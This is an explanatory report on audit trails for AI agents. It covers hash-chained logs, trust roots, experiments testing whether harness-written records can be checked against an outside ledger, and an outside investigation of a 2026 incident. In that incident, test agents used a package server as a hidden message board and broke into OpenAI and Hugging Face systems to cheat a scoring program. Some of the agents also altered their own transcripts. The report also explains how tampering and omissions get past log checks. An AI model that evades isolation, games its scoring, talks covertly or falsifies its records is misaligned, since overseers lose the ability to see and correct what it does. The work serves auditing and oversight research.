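# Trust roots in audit trails for AI systems: where the chain of evidence stops and who can check the checker

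## What an audit trail can prove, and why checking it must stop somewhere

An audit trail is a record of events kept so that someone who was not there can later check what happened. For an AI system, it usually lists which model ran, what input it received, which tools it called and who approved the outcome. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) counts audit trails among the mechanisms that could let outsiders test AI developers' claims about their own systems. The paper mostly seeks evidence that makes a claim more or less likely, rather than certainty. That standard suits audit trails because every method of protecting a record from tampering relies on something the method does not test.

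Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent issue refunds. A customer writes that a parcel never came, and the agent looks up the order and tells the payment processor to send the money back. The model inside the agent reaches the payment system through a harness, the software that runs the agent, passes on its tool calls (requests to outside programs) and usually, as in this case, writes the log. The shop is the operator, the organisation that runs the agent and controls the server where the log is stored. Months later, an auditor, perhaps acting for the shop's bank, has to judge from records what the agent did.

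Suppose the shop claims that no refund above $100 goes out without a person's approval. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and dates it covers, the records that would settle it and their writers, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Even then, refuting the claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. An authentic record of a $900 refund and a complete list of approvals that doesn't include that refund are enough to refute it. Supporting it requires evidence that every refund was recorded. If the records are not enough to do either, Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

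### A three-entry log

Many designs for AI audit trails seal the log with a hash chain, digital signatures, or both. The technique is much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on evidence from agent runs, traces linked hashes to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping and reports that later researchers adapted the idea to logs on machines that an intruder might take over.

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value, called a hash or digest. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing even a comma gives a completely different one. For a good function, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash is computed from both the entry and the previous entry's hash, so it depends on the whole history up to that point.

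A toy function makes the arithmetic visible. Add the previous hash, the order number and the refund in dollars, multiply by 37, and keep the last three digits. The first entry has no predecessor and starts from zero. Three refunds then give:

- Entry 1, order 118, $40: (0 + 118 + 40) × 37 = 5,846, so the hash is 846.
- Entry 2, order 131, $900: (846 + 131 + 900) × 37 = 69,449, so the hash is 449.
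- Entry 3, order 145, $60: (449 + 145 + 60) × 37 = 24,198, so the hash is 198.

Now someone at the shop changes the $900 in entry 2 to $90 and leaves everything else in the file alone. The auditor recomputes the chain from the first entry.

| Entry | Hash in the original log | Auditor's result after the edit | Hash in a rebuilt log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 846 | 846 | 846 |
| 2 | 449 | 479 | 479 |
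| 3 | 198 | 308 | 308 |

Entry 1 still matches. Entry 2 does not, because the log records 449 and the auditor computes 479. Entry 3 also fails, although nobody changed it, because the auditor uses 479 to compute the next hash and gets 308. (An attacker could defeat this toy hash by raising the refund by ten and lowering the order number by ten, which leaves the hash unchanged. Real hash functions are designed to prevent this.) *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions from a separate machine, uses the same structure with the standard hash function SHA-256. Each row contains a sequence number, the previous row's hash and its own hash. A checking program reports the first break and whether it is a gap, a wrong predecessor or an altered row.

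A person who can edit entry 2 can usually also edit the hashes in the last column of the table. Once they replace the old values with 479 and 308, the auditor's recomputation finds no mismatch, and a script can do the same for a million entries. Cutting the log short is even easier, because deleting entry 3 leaves a two-entry log that passes the same check. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screen for AI agents that design genomes, reports this weakness in its own log. The chain there detects accidents and tampering by people without special access, but an administrator who controls both the log and the verifier can rewrite the chain from any point.

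The number 198 survives the rewrite only if someone outside the shop wrote it down. Such an outside copy, signed and stored with the length of the log, is called a checkpoint. It lets the auditor detect both a rebuilt chain and a shortened one, but only for entries made before the outsider received it. Without a checkpoint, the auditor still has to trust the operator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly says that append-only logs, which accept new entries but no changes, may give evidence of tampering, but that running one within the operator's own domain does not by itself remove the need to trust the operator.

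A digital signature limits who can carry out the rewrite. The signer uses a private key to compute a value from the data, and anyone with the matching public key can check that value. Suzuki and Abe (2026), in *A Verifier-Centric Conceptual Model for Digital Credential Ecosystems*, hold that a valid signature establishes only that the controller of the key signed this data and that the data has not changed since. Even the first of these facts depends on an assumption about whose key it is. If the shop signs its last hash with a key on the same server, whoever rebuilds the log can sign 308 as easily as the harness signed 198. If the editor cannot reach the key, the rebuilt log fails the signature check. The auditor therefore has to find out who can use the key, rather than who can edit the file.

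### Changes that leave no mismatch

A hidden transition is a change in what ran, what happened or what the record contains that leaves the record looking consistent to a checker. Whether a change is hidden therefore depends on what the checker has. An auditor who has only the file can't tell that the $90 in the rebuilt log is forged, but it is obvious to one who also has the number 198.

An action that the harness never logged is harder to detect than the familiar case of an edited entry, because no entry was changed and no part of the chain was rebuilt. If the agent pays out $900 and the harness writes no entry, the chain links the previous refund directly to the next one, and a seal over the recorded entries cannot reveal that one is missing. In a teaching case that Zhao constructed, an agent's signed and chained log lists three external emails and passes verification, while the mail gateway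 shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Designers know about this gap. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) aims to let outsiders verify a log without trusting the operator, but explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal.

The log can also fail to show that the model was swapped. The shop may have replaced the model it tested with a cheaper one, or its supplier may have changed the model without changing its name. Every refund still appears in the log with the right amount, but the model's name is only a text field, and a harness that copies it from an old configuration file will keep writing the old name. To check that the deployed agent is the documented one, Zhao asks for matching identifiers of the model, its tool definitions and its controls, such as the approval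 step. This catches a careless operator whose records disagree, but not one whose harness writes the expected identifiers regardless of what is running.

All of these problems can be addressed. An outside party can hold checkpoints, the payment processor's list can reveal a refund missing from the shop's log, and some chips can issue an attestation, a signed statement about which software they are running. But the auditor then has to rely on the checkpoint holder, the processor and the chip maker.

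### The regress

The auditor's own tools also need checking. The auditor uses a program to check the log because recomputing a million hashes by hand is impractical. A faulty or doctored program could report any log as valid, so the auditor checks the publisher's signature on the program. That check requires the publisher's public key, but a forger who supplied a false program could have supplied a false key too. The auditor therefore looks for a certificate, a document in which an authority states that the key belongs to the publisher. The authority signed the certificate with its own key, which the auditor's computer accepts because someone chose to include it in the operating system.

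More elaborate schemes verify more but still rely on evidence they don't verify. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a system in which a model helps to judge grant applications inside protected hardware. An outsider can verify that the hardware's signature is valid; that the approved model, scoring rubric and prompt were loaded; that the output has not changed; that the model judged the file the applicant submitted; and that the timestamp predates any dispute. These checks would catch the swapped model, but they rely on the processor manufacturer's certificates, a reference list of approved software, the agency's copy of the original file and a time authority, without testing any of them.

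Greek sceptics described the general form of this problem. Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, recorded five "modes" for bringing an opponent to suspend judgement, and three of them apply to an auditor. Each proof may need another proof, without end. The arguer may stop at an unproven assumption. Or the proof may depend on what it was meant to establish, as when an auditor uses a log to verify a program and the same program to verify the log. The modes are named after the sceptic Agrippa, and philosophers call these three outcomes Agrippa's trilemma or the Münchhausen trilemma.

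Foundationalists reply that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs, and that all other justified beliefs ultimately rest on these. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism*, many foundationalists say this basic justification comes from experience.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, coherentists think a belief is justified by belonging to a coherent web of beliefs. They deny that justification passes along a line from one belief to the next. Critics object that a system of beliefs can be perfectly coherent and still have no connection to what its holder is experiencing.

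Infinitists accept that the chain of reasons has no last member, because any reason needs another once somebody challenges it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*, they grant that every chain anyone actually recites comes to an end, but deny that its last reason is immune to challenge.

The objection to coherentism applies equally to the rebuilt refund log, where all the hashes agree but the $900 is gone. An audit therefore cannot rely on internal consistency alone. An auditor with a report due cannot keep checking forever either, so the audit has to stop at an assumption. The closest view in philosophy is what the encyclopedia's entry on scepticism calls positism, which holds that chains of reasons end in posits that nothing justifies but that nobody could reason without. Its opponents object that needing an assumption is no reason to think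 it true.

Sextus makes the complaint sharper by asking why, if assuming things helps to prove anything, we don't just assume the conclusion. A shop that asks its auditor to assume that its staff never rewrite logs is very nearly asking her to assume that the log is true. An assumption is worth stopping at only when the checker has better grounds for it than for the claim it supports. Assuming that the payment processor is honest may meet this test, if the processor has its own books to balance and nothing to gain from hiding the shop's refunds, but assuming the same of the shop's log administrator does not.

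### Assumptions that engineers choose and name

Security engineers accept that the chain stops somewhere and concentrate on where it stops. A system's trusted computing base is all the hardware and software whose failure could break a given security property. "Trusted" means that the property depends on these parts, whether or not they deserve trust. For the refund log, the base includes the harness, the operating system under it, the machine, and the software that holds the signing key. Engineers try to keep the base small enough to examine closely, and to arrange the rest of the system so that faults there cannot damage the property.

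A trust anchor is the starting point of a particular verification. In internet standards, the term refers to a key or its digest, with some associated data. Suzuki and Abe define the anchor by the key's role in the verifier's reasoning, where it stands for the set of propositions that the verifier has decided to take as true. Although software often works upwards from the signed document to the authority, the logic runs the other way, starting from an assumption that the verifier chose.

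Suzuki and Abe write the decision to accept something as *D*(*E*, *A*, *R*, *P*), where *E* is the evidence a computer can process, *A* the assumptions, *R* the rules of inference and *P* the verifier's policy on what to accept. This shorthand helps sort out what an auditor has received. If the shop's server sends her the log entries and she recomputes the hashes, the entries go into *E*. If the server only reports that the chain is valid, she has to add to *A* the assumption that the server did the computation correctly. She can delegate the computation, but if someone else chooses what to assume, the verification is no longer hers. Suzuki and Abe recommend recording each assumption, where possible, with its subject, scope, date and responsible party, so that when one fails people can find the conclusions that depended on it.

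The list should also be short, because every trust root a check depends on is another way for it to fail. Suppose a check is sound only if all its roots are sound, and each root independently has a 99 per cent chance of being so (an invented figure). With five roots, the check has a 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or about 95 per cent, chance of being sound; with twenty, the chance is about 82 per cent. Adding a second, separate record makes the trail harder to falsify, because anyone who wants to hide a refund has to corrupt both records. If each record fails independently one time in a hundred, both fail one time in ten thousand. Most of that gain disappears when the two records share an administrator or a signing key, so an extra trust root can be worth having if it supports a separate record and does not depend on the existing roots.

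### Four questions for an audit trail

Anyone who relies on an audit trail can put four questions to it, and the refund log gives a first idea of the answers.

An audit trail's declared trust base is a published list of every trust root on which the check depends. A trust root is any key, device, program or institution whose reliability the check assumes without testing. The shop's list would contain the harness, the server, the signing key, the staff with administrator access, the auditor's checking program and the holder of the outside checkpoint. Listing only "SHA-256 hash chain" would leave out all of these and name the component least likely to fail.

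To test a claim, the auditor needs an independent verification path, one that doesn't pass through the party making the claim or share that party's trust roots. She can ask the payment processor for its list of refunds and compare it with the log. A refund that appears only in the processor's list suggests a missing log entry, and one that appears only in the log suggests an invented or failed payment. The list has to come directly from the processor, because a copy exported by the shop would make the check depend on the shop again.

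Once a thief has the signing key, new forgeries verify just as well as honest entries. A key-compromise procedure settles who may withdraw the key, how checkers learn of the withdrawal, and how they tell genuine old signatures from backdated forgeries. Technical measures can help. Schneier and Kelsey, in the work that *NovaFabric* cites, used hashing to prevent an intruder from undetectably altering entries made before the break-in, but this does not protect entries made afterward.

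A residual-trust statement records what the auditor must still take on trust after every check has passed, and names who could falsify the evidence undetected. Zhao comes close to this with a column headed "Out of reach", which gives the part of each of six common claims that no listed record can settle. Suppose the shop's log agrees with the outside checkpoint, the approvals list is complete and the processor's list matches. A refund in store credit could still be missing, because it never reaches the processor. So could a payment that the shop and the processor agreed to leave out of both records. None of the files shows whether the employee who approved the $900 had read the request.

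## Records an agent's own software writes: the Hearsay experiments

In the refund example, the harness both sent the refund and wrote the log entry about it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether someone who was not there can check such a record. The paper borrows the courtroom term "hearsay" for a record that only its own writer vouches for, and calls a record "evidentiary" if an outsider can check it without trusting the writer.

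An outsider might rely on a seal, which is a hash chain or signature that the harness applies to its own log, or read the log closely. The study compares both methods with using a second writer, a party outside the harness's control that records the same events separately. All the experiments use coding agents, which repair software by reading files, editing them and running tests.

### One writer in all sixteen frameworks

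The researchers first examined the public source code of sixteen agent frameworks already in use, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands. None keeps a record that an outsider can check against something the framework did not write. Three keep an append-only log, but the framework itself writes the log and, in one case, also computes its checksum. The other thirteen either keep no such log or keep session files that the framework rewrites or deletes in normal use.

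A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company repeated the work and also found no outside record in any framework. The two models disagreed only over whether to give one framework partial credit. Two human annotators reviewed only 33 of the audit's verdicts, none of them about audit logs. They agreed with 26, just short of the 80% that the researchers had set in advance, so the paper does not rely on the verdicts about those other features. The code is public, so anyone who knows of a counterexample can refute the finding about outside records by pointing to the relevant line.

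The sixteen do not fully represent current practice, because four had almost no code changes in the year before the audit and the researchers had to leave out closed-source products such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

### A seal over a false record

Dai and colleagues tested whether a hash chain can expose a false record when the software writing the record is at fault. They added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, an open-source coding assistant, then modified aider to falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs it omitted the model's first reply. In another 14 it added a closing paragraph that the model had not produced, claiming that the tests had run again and passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

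The chain worked as designed, because nobody changed an entry after the program wrote it. In the previous section, hiding the $900 refund required rebuilding the chain, which an outside checkpoint would have exposed. Here the record was already false when the program wrote it, so nobody needed to rebuild the chain, and an outsider's checkpoint of aider's log would hold a valid hash of a false record.

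The study also found a harness that loses entries even when no one interferes with it. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, or adds an argument the harness doesn't accept, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for another, and its saved record omits both the reply and the rejection. In 28 runs with the model GPT-5.5, 37 of 412 tool calls (9%) were missing from the saved records, and 19 of the runs were missing at least one. Because SWE-agent rejected these replies, the missing calls are actions the model attempted but didn't carry out, which may be what interests someone evaluating its safety.

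The researchers found that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, though they look orderly and complete. Nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent.

Qin, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces* that agents running on a local machine can delete or rewrite the records of their own runs, sometimes without being asked. Outside experiments, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found small-scale spoofing in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face.

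### What a careful reader can tell

To test whether a good investigator can see that something is wrong when the seal does not help, Dai and colleagues had five harnesses attempt fourteen repair tasks. Eight recreate faults from real production incidents in small new code repositories, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software issues. Each harness tried each task twice, for at most seven minutes, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model, for a total of 140 runs. The researchers later repeated all 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran 84 more with GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses.

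The readers were three AI models and a panel of people. A reader received the harness's record of one run, along with the failing test's output from before the run and the final code changes, neither of which the harness had written. The reader then had to describe the agent's steps, name the fault, judge whether the agent had fixed it, and decide whether anyone had altered the record. The models also had to quote the passages that supported each answer and label the source of each quotation. A mechanical rule then found each quotation and determined who had written it. The rule counted a quotation as corroborated if it came from anything other than the agent's own words. This test is lenient because it accepts even tool output recorded by the harness.

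| Reader | Named the fault | Evidence corroborated, by the reader's own account | Evidence corroborated, by the rule | Altered copies called altered | Clean originals called altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| Human annotators | 11 of 14 runs | not measured | not measured | 37% | 10% |

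Records are useful for finding faults. No model named the fault in more than 17% of runs from the final code alone. Some of the improvement came from the two outside items, though, since Sonnet could name the fault in 64% of runs from those two alone. The scores also depend on the grading model. The table gives the majority verdict of three graders. Sonnet scored 72% with the strictest grader instead of 91%, but the order of the three readers didn't change.

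All three models overrated their evidence, by 18, 55 and 46 points. Before the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers predicted a gap of at least 10 points for Sonnet, and they found 30. Five annotators checked the mechanical rule on 100 quotations and agreed with it on 82. When they disagreed with the rule about who had written a passage, they were usually stricter, so using their judgments would make the measured overrating slightly larger. An operator who asks a model to summarise a log and rate the support for each statement should therefore expect ratings that are too high.

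For the last two columns of the table, the researchers altered copies of 115 records in one place each, by removing, changing or adding an entry. To keep readers from succeeding by spotting clumsy editing, they revised their alteration script over five rounds, until Sonnet, shown both copies side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time. DeepSeek picked correctly in 61% of the same pairs, which is better than chance, so some traces of editing remained. In the actual test, a reader saw only one copy.

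Dai and colleagues are a little generous to Sonnet when they treat it as the best reader and conclude that the best reader misses half of the alterations. Subtracting each model's false-alarm rate from its detection rate gives both Sonnet and Gemini 43.5 points, so Gemini seems to separate altered from clean records about as well but flags records far more often. Neither would be much use to an auditor with a thousand clean records, who would investigate about 50 of them when relying on Sonnet and more than 400 when relying on Gemini. The human annotators scored lower than all three models on this measure, but they were volunteers who knew the researchers, and trained investigators might do better.

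Missing entries were especially hard to notice. Sonnet caught 39% of the removals and DeepSeek 22%. The researchers also showed both models the falsified aider records and asked directly whether each was a faithful account. Sonnet called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called honest records unfaithful more often than false ones. Sonnet flagged the invented paragraph all 14 times, but when asked only what had happened in the run, it had quoted the same paragraph every time as the agent's own report.

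### A ledger outside the harness

Every harness has to call the model and act on its environment, so Dai and colleagues placed their second writer at these two points. All traffic with the model passes through a proxy, a relay program that logs every request and reply. The sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent works, logs each process that starts and each file that changes. Both logs go into a ledger outside the harness. Each row of the ledger contains the hash of the previous row, and a public time-stamping service dates the latest row. Another small program copies the harness's record while the harness is still writing it, which exposes any later edit to the file.

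The comparison first splits the harness's record into units, each a piece of the model's text, the arguments of one tool call, or the output of one tool. It then checks the record and the ledger against each other. A unit found only in the ledger is an omission from the record, while a unit found only in the record is an invention or an altered entry.

Suppose the refund agent's ledger holds refunds of $40, $900 and $60, and the log holds $40, $90 and $60. Checking in both directions finds two unmatched amounts, the $900 in the ledger and the $90 in the log. Together, they show that someone changed an entry and what the original amount was.

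Financial auditors have long checked both that recorded events happened and that every event was recorded. Zhao points to an international auditing standard that distinguishes these two properties as occurrence and completeness. A hash chain protects a third property, integrity, which means only that entries have not changed since they were recorded. A log can have integrity even if it includes events that never happened and omits others that did.

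Some mismatches have harmless causes. For example, a harness may write a status message into its record that it never sends to the model, so the ledger has no copy. The researchers therefore wrote a short list of exemptions based on where a unit sits in the record or how it relates to the traffic. They did not base any exemption on particular wording, because a harness that falsifies its record could copy the wording.

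Giving the models the ledger alone did not help. On the first 140 runs, it changed how often they named the fault by at most about two percentage points. The gains below come from the mechanical comparison.

### How much the comparison caught

The comparison detected all 14 missing replies and all 14 invented paragraphs in the 28 falsified aider runs. The harder tests used altered copies of ordinary records.

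| Test | Alterations reported | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet runs, with the original available for comparison | 98 of 115 | not measurable |
| DeepSeek runs, one record at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand, 1 of 115 with all exemptions |
| GPT-5.5 runs, with all rules fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs on two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

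The second row is closer to an auditor's position than the first, because an auditor has one record and no clean original. The checks found 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 changed entries and 38 of 43 inventions. But under the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, the checks also flagged nearly a third of the clean records. Most of these false alarms occurred because the run ended before the last tool output went back to the model, so the ledger held no copy of it. The researchers had exempted this case beforehand for one record format, and they extended the exemption to two more after seeing the results. The exemption is sensible, but they got down to a single false alarm partly by fitting the rules to the data.

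The GPT-5.5 runs answer that objection, because the researchers committed every rule and exemption before the first run. The checks then flagged none of the 84 clean records in error. They did report missing entries in 15 of them, but those gaps were real, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. Checks that hardly ever fire would also produce no false alarms, so the researchers compared clean records from this test and the previous one with the ledger of a run on a different task. The checks flagged all 199. Even so, zero out of 84 is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%, or higher because many of the runs share a task.

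The scoring script the researchers had registered could not read one harness's database export properly and counted only three of that harness's eight omissions. The figure of 52 in the last row depends on decoding the export afterwards.

A clean result from the ledger comparison is much stronger evidence that nothing was omitted than a pass from Sonnet. Sonnet missed 61% of the removed entries and passed 95% of the clean records, so a pass lowers the odds of an omission by a factor of only about 1.6 (95/61), which is little help to an auditor. The ledger comparison missed 1 omission in 44, so a clean result lowers the odds by a factor of about 44. That figure is rough, since one more miss would have halved it, but even half of it would be far larger than Sonnet's. It applies to omissions like those in the experiment.

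Someone who knows the rules might do better than a script that alters records blindly, so the researchers gave DeepSeek the rules, the exemptions and the ledger entries, and asked it to add one fabrication to each of 100 records over two rounds. All 65 attempts that used new text failed. All 35 that repeated something the model had really said got through, because the original rule checked only whether the text appears in the ledger, not how many times. Under a stricter version, most ledger entries can support only one entry in the record. After a repair between the rounds, this version caught all 50 attempts in the second round. It also raised two false alarms on 21 clean records from one harness, where the original rule raised none.

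### From the operator to the model's provider

The comparison assumes that the harness can neither write to the ledger nor get around the proxy. In the earlier runs, nothing enforced this. The harness inherited the password for the ledger's database and could have added genuine-looking rows in the second writer's name, though none of the five harnesses did. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers gave each writer its own credentials and blocked all network access except through the proxy, and no outside connection succeeded.

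Trusting the ledger also requires trusting the operator, who runs the sandbox and owns the database, and so can switch off the ledger's append-only protection and rewrite the rows. To compare the ledger with records the operator could not change, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and the checks gave the same findings when run on the provider's copies.

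This means trusting the provider, whose storage the study did not test. It also works only where the provider has copies. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of 426 out of 584 calls. Those all matched, but the other 158 had no outside copy to compare. The researchers also acted as both operator and auditor when they fetched the copies. A real auditor would want them straight from the provider, just as the shop's auditor wants the refund list straight from the payment processor. If a company runs agents on its own models, it is both operator and provider, and a match between its two copies proves much less.

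A harness can also give the model false information. In one experiment, a modified harness changed the output of a failing test to a pass before either the model or the record received it. The false result then reached the model through the proxy, so the ledger's record of that traffic contained it, and a provider's copy would too. The sandbox's log of exit codes, the numbers that programs return to signal success or failure, exposed the change. It showed the failed test in all 11 runs in which the harness had a failure to hide, with no false alarms in 14 control runs. But only the operator holds that log, so the study has no outside evidence to catch an operator who wants to pass off a failed test as a success and is willing to edit the exit codes.

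The checks have smaller blind spots. They don't read the prompts that the harness writes. If a harness alters the final tool output of a run, at most an exit code in the ledger can contradict it, because that output never goes back to the model.

The experiments also cover only fourteen tasks of at most seven minutes each, five harnesses and one operator. Every task was designed to work without network access, so no agent sent an email or paid anyone. For actions like those, the sandbox could record the outgoing request, but evidence of what followed would have to come from a mail gateway or a payment processor.

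### Why one exception refutes a claim

Zhao proves that, for one common type of claim, neither a better seal nor a cleverer reader can remove the need for the second writer. Claims of this type have the form "every action of this kind met the policy". In the running example, a firm's policy allows its agent to send an external email with an attachment only if a person has first approved the recipient and the file. A separate authorisation server records each approval as a grant.

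The proof depends on a simple model. The audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own log. It may leave out an action but never records one it did not take. Independent writers, such as the mail gateway and the authorisation server, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot change their records. A "world" is one possible history of the period, including all the records. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

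In one possible world, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with grants. In another, it also sends *c*, which has no grant, and leaves *c* out of its log. The claim is true in the first world and false in the second, but the log lists only *a* and *b* in both, so a rule that reads only the log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second world and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule can only answer "undecidable". Zhao's lemma states this result for any pair of worlds that have the same records but differ on the claim.

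The corollary on coverage generalises the example. Suppose that, whatever happened, one more violating action could have taken place without changing any independent record. Then no sound rule ever returns "supported". If the claim is false, that verdict is wrong. If the claim is true, one further violation that the audited party omits from its log would make the claim false without changing the records, so the lemma rules out the verdict in this case too.

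Signatures, hash chains and even independently held checkpoints don't reveal an omitted email if they cover only the entries that the audited party submits. The omission alters none of those entries, so every check still passes. This is the corollary on integrity and completeness, and Zhao cites the 28 falsified aider runs as a measured example of it.

The same reasoning applies to approvals. If only the agent's own interface recorded that a person clicked "confirm", identical records could exist even if nobody had clicked it.

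Under the same model, a single unapproved refund would refute the shop's claim. In the email case, the gateway shows that an email with an attachment went to an outside address, the agent's own log shows that the agent sent it, and the complete list of grants contains none that covers it. The claim is therefore false in every world that fits these records, however many other emails are missing from the log. One exception refutes a claim about every action, but the claim is true only if there are no exceptions, even among actions that nobody recorded.

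Even refutation needs one complete record, because the violation is the absence of a grant. For another email in the same case, the server had lost its log for the relevant hour. A missing grant could mean either that nobody approved the email or that the record of the approval was lost with the log, so the verdict on that email is "undecidable".

In the example of four delivered emails and three logged ones, no grant matches the fourth. This alone doesn't refute the claim, which covers only emails that the agent sent, because a person may have sent the fourth from the shared account. If the gateway had recorded which program sent the email, and it was the agent, the email would have refuted the claim, provided that the list of grants was complete. If a person had sent it, the auditor would still have had to match every remaining delivery to a grant to support the claim.

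### If the second writer makes mistakes

Zhao's proofs assume that independent writers are accurate. Without that assumption, the lemma applies to the second writer too. If the gateway can miss an email, any gateway log is consistent with a violating email having been missed, so no sound rule can return "supported". If the gateway can also record an email that was never sent, its entry alone is not enough to refute a claim.

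The study by Dai and colleagues shows that second writers make mistakes. In the runs with DeepSeek, the comparison could match 2,082 of 2,144 model calls. Most of the rest were submissions with no content to compare, but 12 were commands too short for the ledger's writer to treat as units. When a model produced badly formed tool arguments, the ledger's writer dropped them. One run contained enough unusual characters to crash both writers, and the researchers had to rebuild its chain from files on disk. None of this was malicious, but an auditor who assumed the ledger was infallible would have blamed the harness for some of these gaps.

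In the experiment with the lying harness, the proxy recorded exactly what passed through it, so it was accurate in Zhao's sense, but its record still contained a false test result. A mail gateway can likewise prove that a message was sent, but not that its contents are true.

Zhao's other assumption, that the audited party never invents an action, is also too strong in general, since the modified aider did so. An invented email does little to undermine a claim that every email had approval, because it only adds one more email that needs a grant. But a single invented entry may be enough to fake a claim such as "the agent ran every test before finishing". The comparison from record to ledger is designed to catch such entries.

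In practice, an auditor has to treat the accuracy of each independent writer as a trust root and find out where it fails. No real writer is perfect, so "supported" means only that a violation would very probably have shown up, which is weaker than what it means in the proof. That probability depends on the deployment and can be measured. Zhao outlines a suitable trial but has not run it. The tester would plant known violations among complete records, delete some of the records, re-sign the shortened log, and count how often an auditor still reaches the right verdict.

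## The outside investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to use an internal server that supplied their software packages as a message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they also reached the internet and broke into parts of the research systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could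 cheat it. About 95% ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, joined them as a contractor. Their job was harder than the refund auditor's because OpenAI had built the models, run the agents, kept the records and chosen which records to hand over. Some of the agents had also tried to falsify those records. The investigators had no separate ledger, like the one Dai and colleagues kept outside the harness, to compare with what they received.

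### Six days on OpenAI's premises

Wijk and colleagues planned one visit, from July 29 to 31, but made three, returning on August 5–6 and August 15–16, for six days in total. METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they requested data and waited for OpenAI to supply it.

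OpenAI set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as July 7 to 13, when nearly all the transcripts were produced. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. They left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how far the security breach extended and how well OpenAI handled it.

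METR had just published its view of what a full investigation needs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted outsiders to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The investigators interviewed staff and, by the third visit, had nearly complete transcripts.

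The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution after the model had broken into another company, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether the model would do the same again in a similar situation. Their account of its motives therefore rests on what it wrote during the incident.

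### Two sets of records

One set of evidence was the message board, which consisted of entries the agents had stored on the package server. OpenAI copied about 20 million entries from the server on July 20, and about 1.2 million of them began with the prefix that agents used for messages. From these, Wijk and colleagues identified some 63,000 separate messages and 6,000 files, many of which the agents had split into hundreds of pieces. They examined the other entries with an OpenAI researcher and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

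The other set contained transcripts, which record an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI first supplied about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, it ran a simpler search for every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 that contained the message board's address, and found 1,196. Allowing for overlap, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the roughly 7% that agents had altered in places.

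An audit is weaker when the audited party selects the evidence. Someone searching for signs of intrusion has to decide what counts as one, and an outsider can't easily tell what the search missed. A search for one fixed piece of text, similar to what the investigators had proposed, leaves less room for judgement, but only OpenAI could run it.

### Tracing a hundred messages

The messages and the transcripts came from different systems, so the investigators could check one against the other. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. If the transcripts were complete, they would contain that action for every message.

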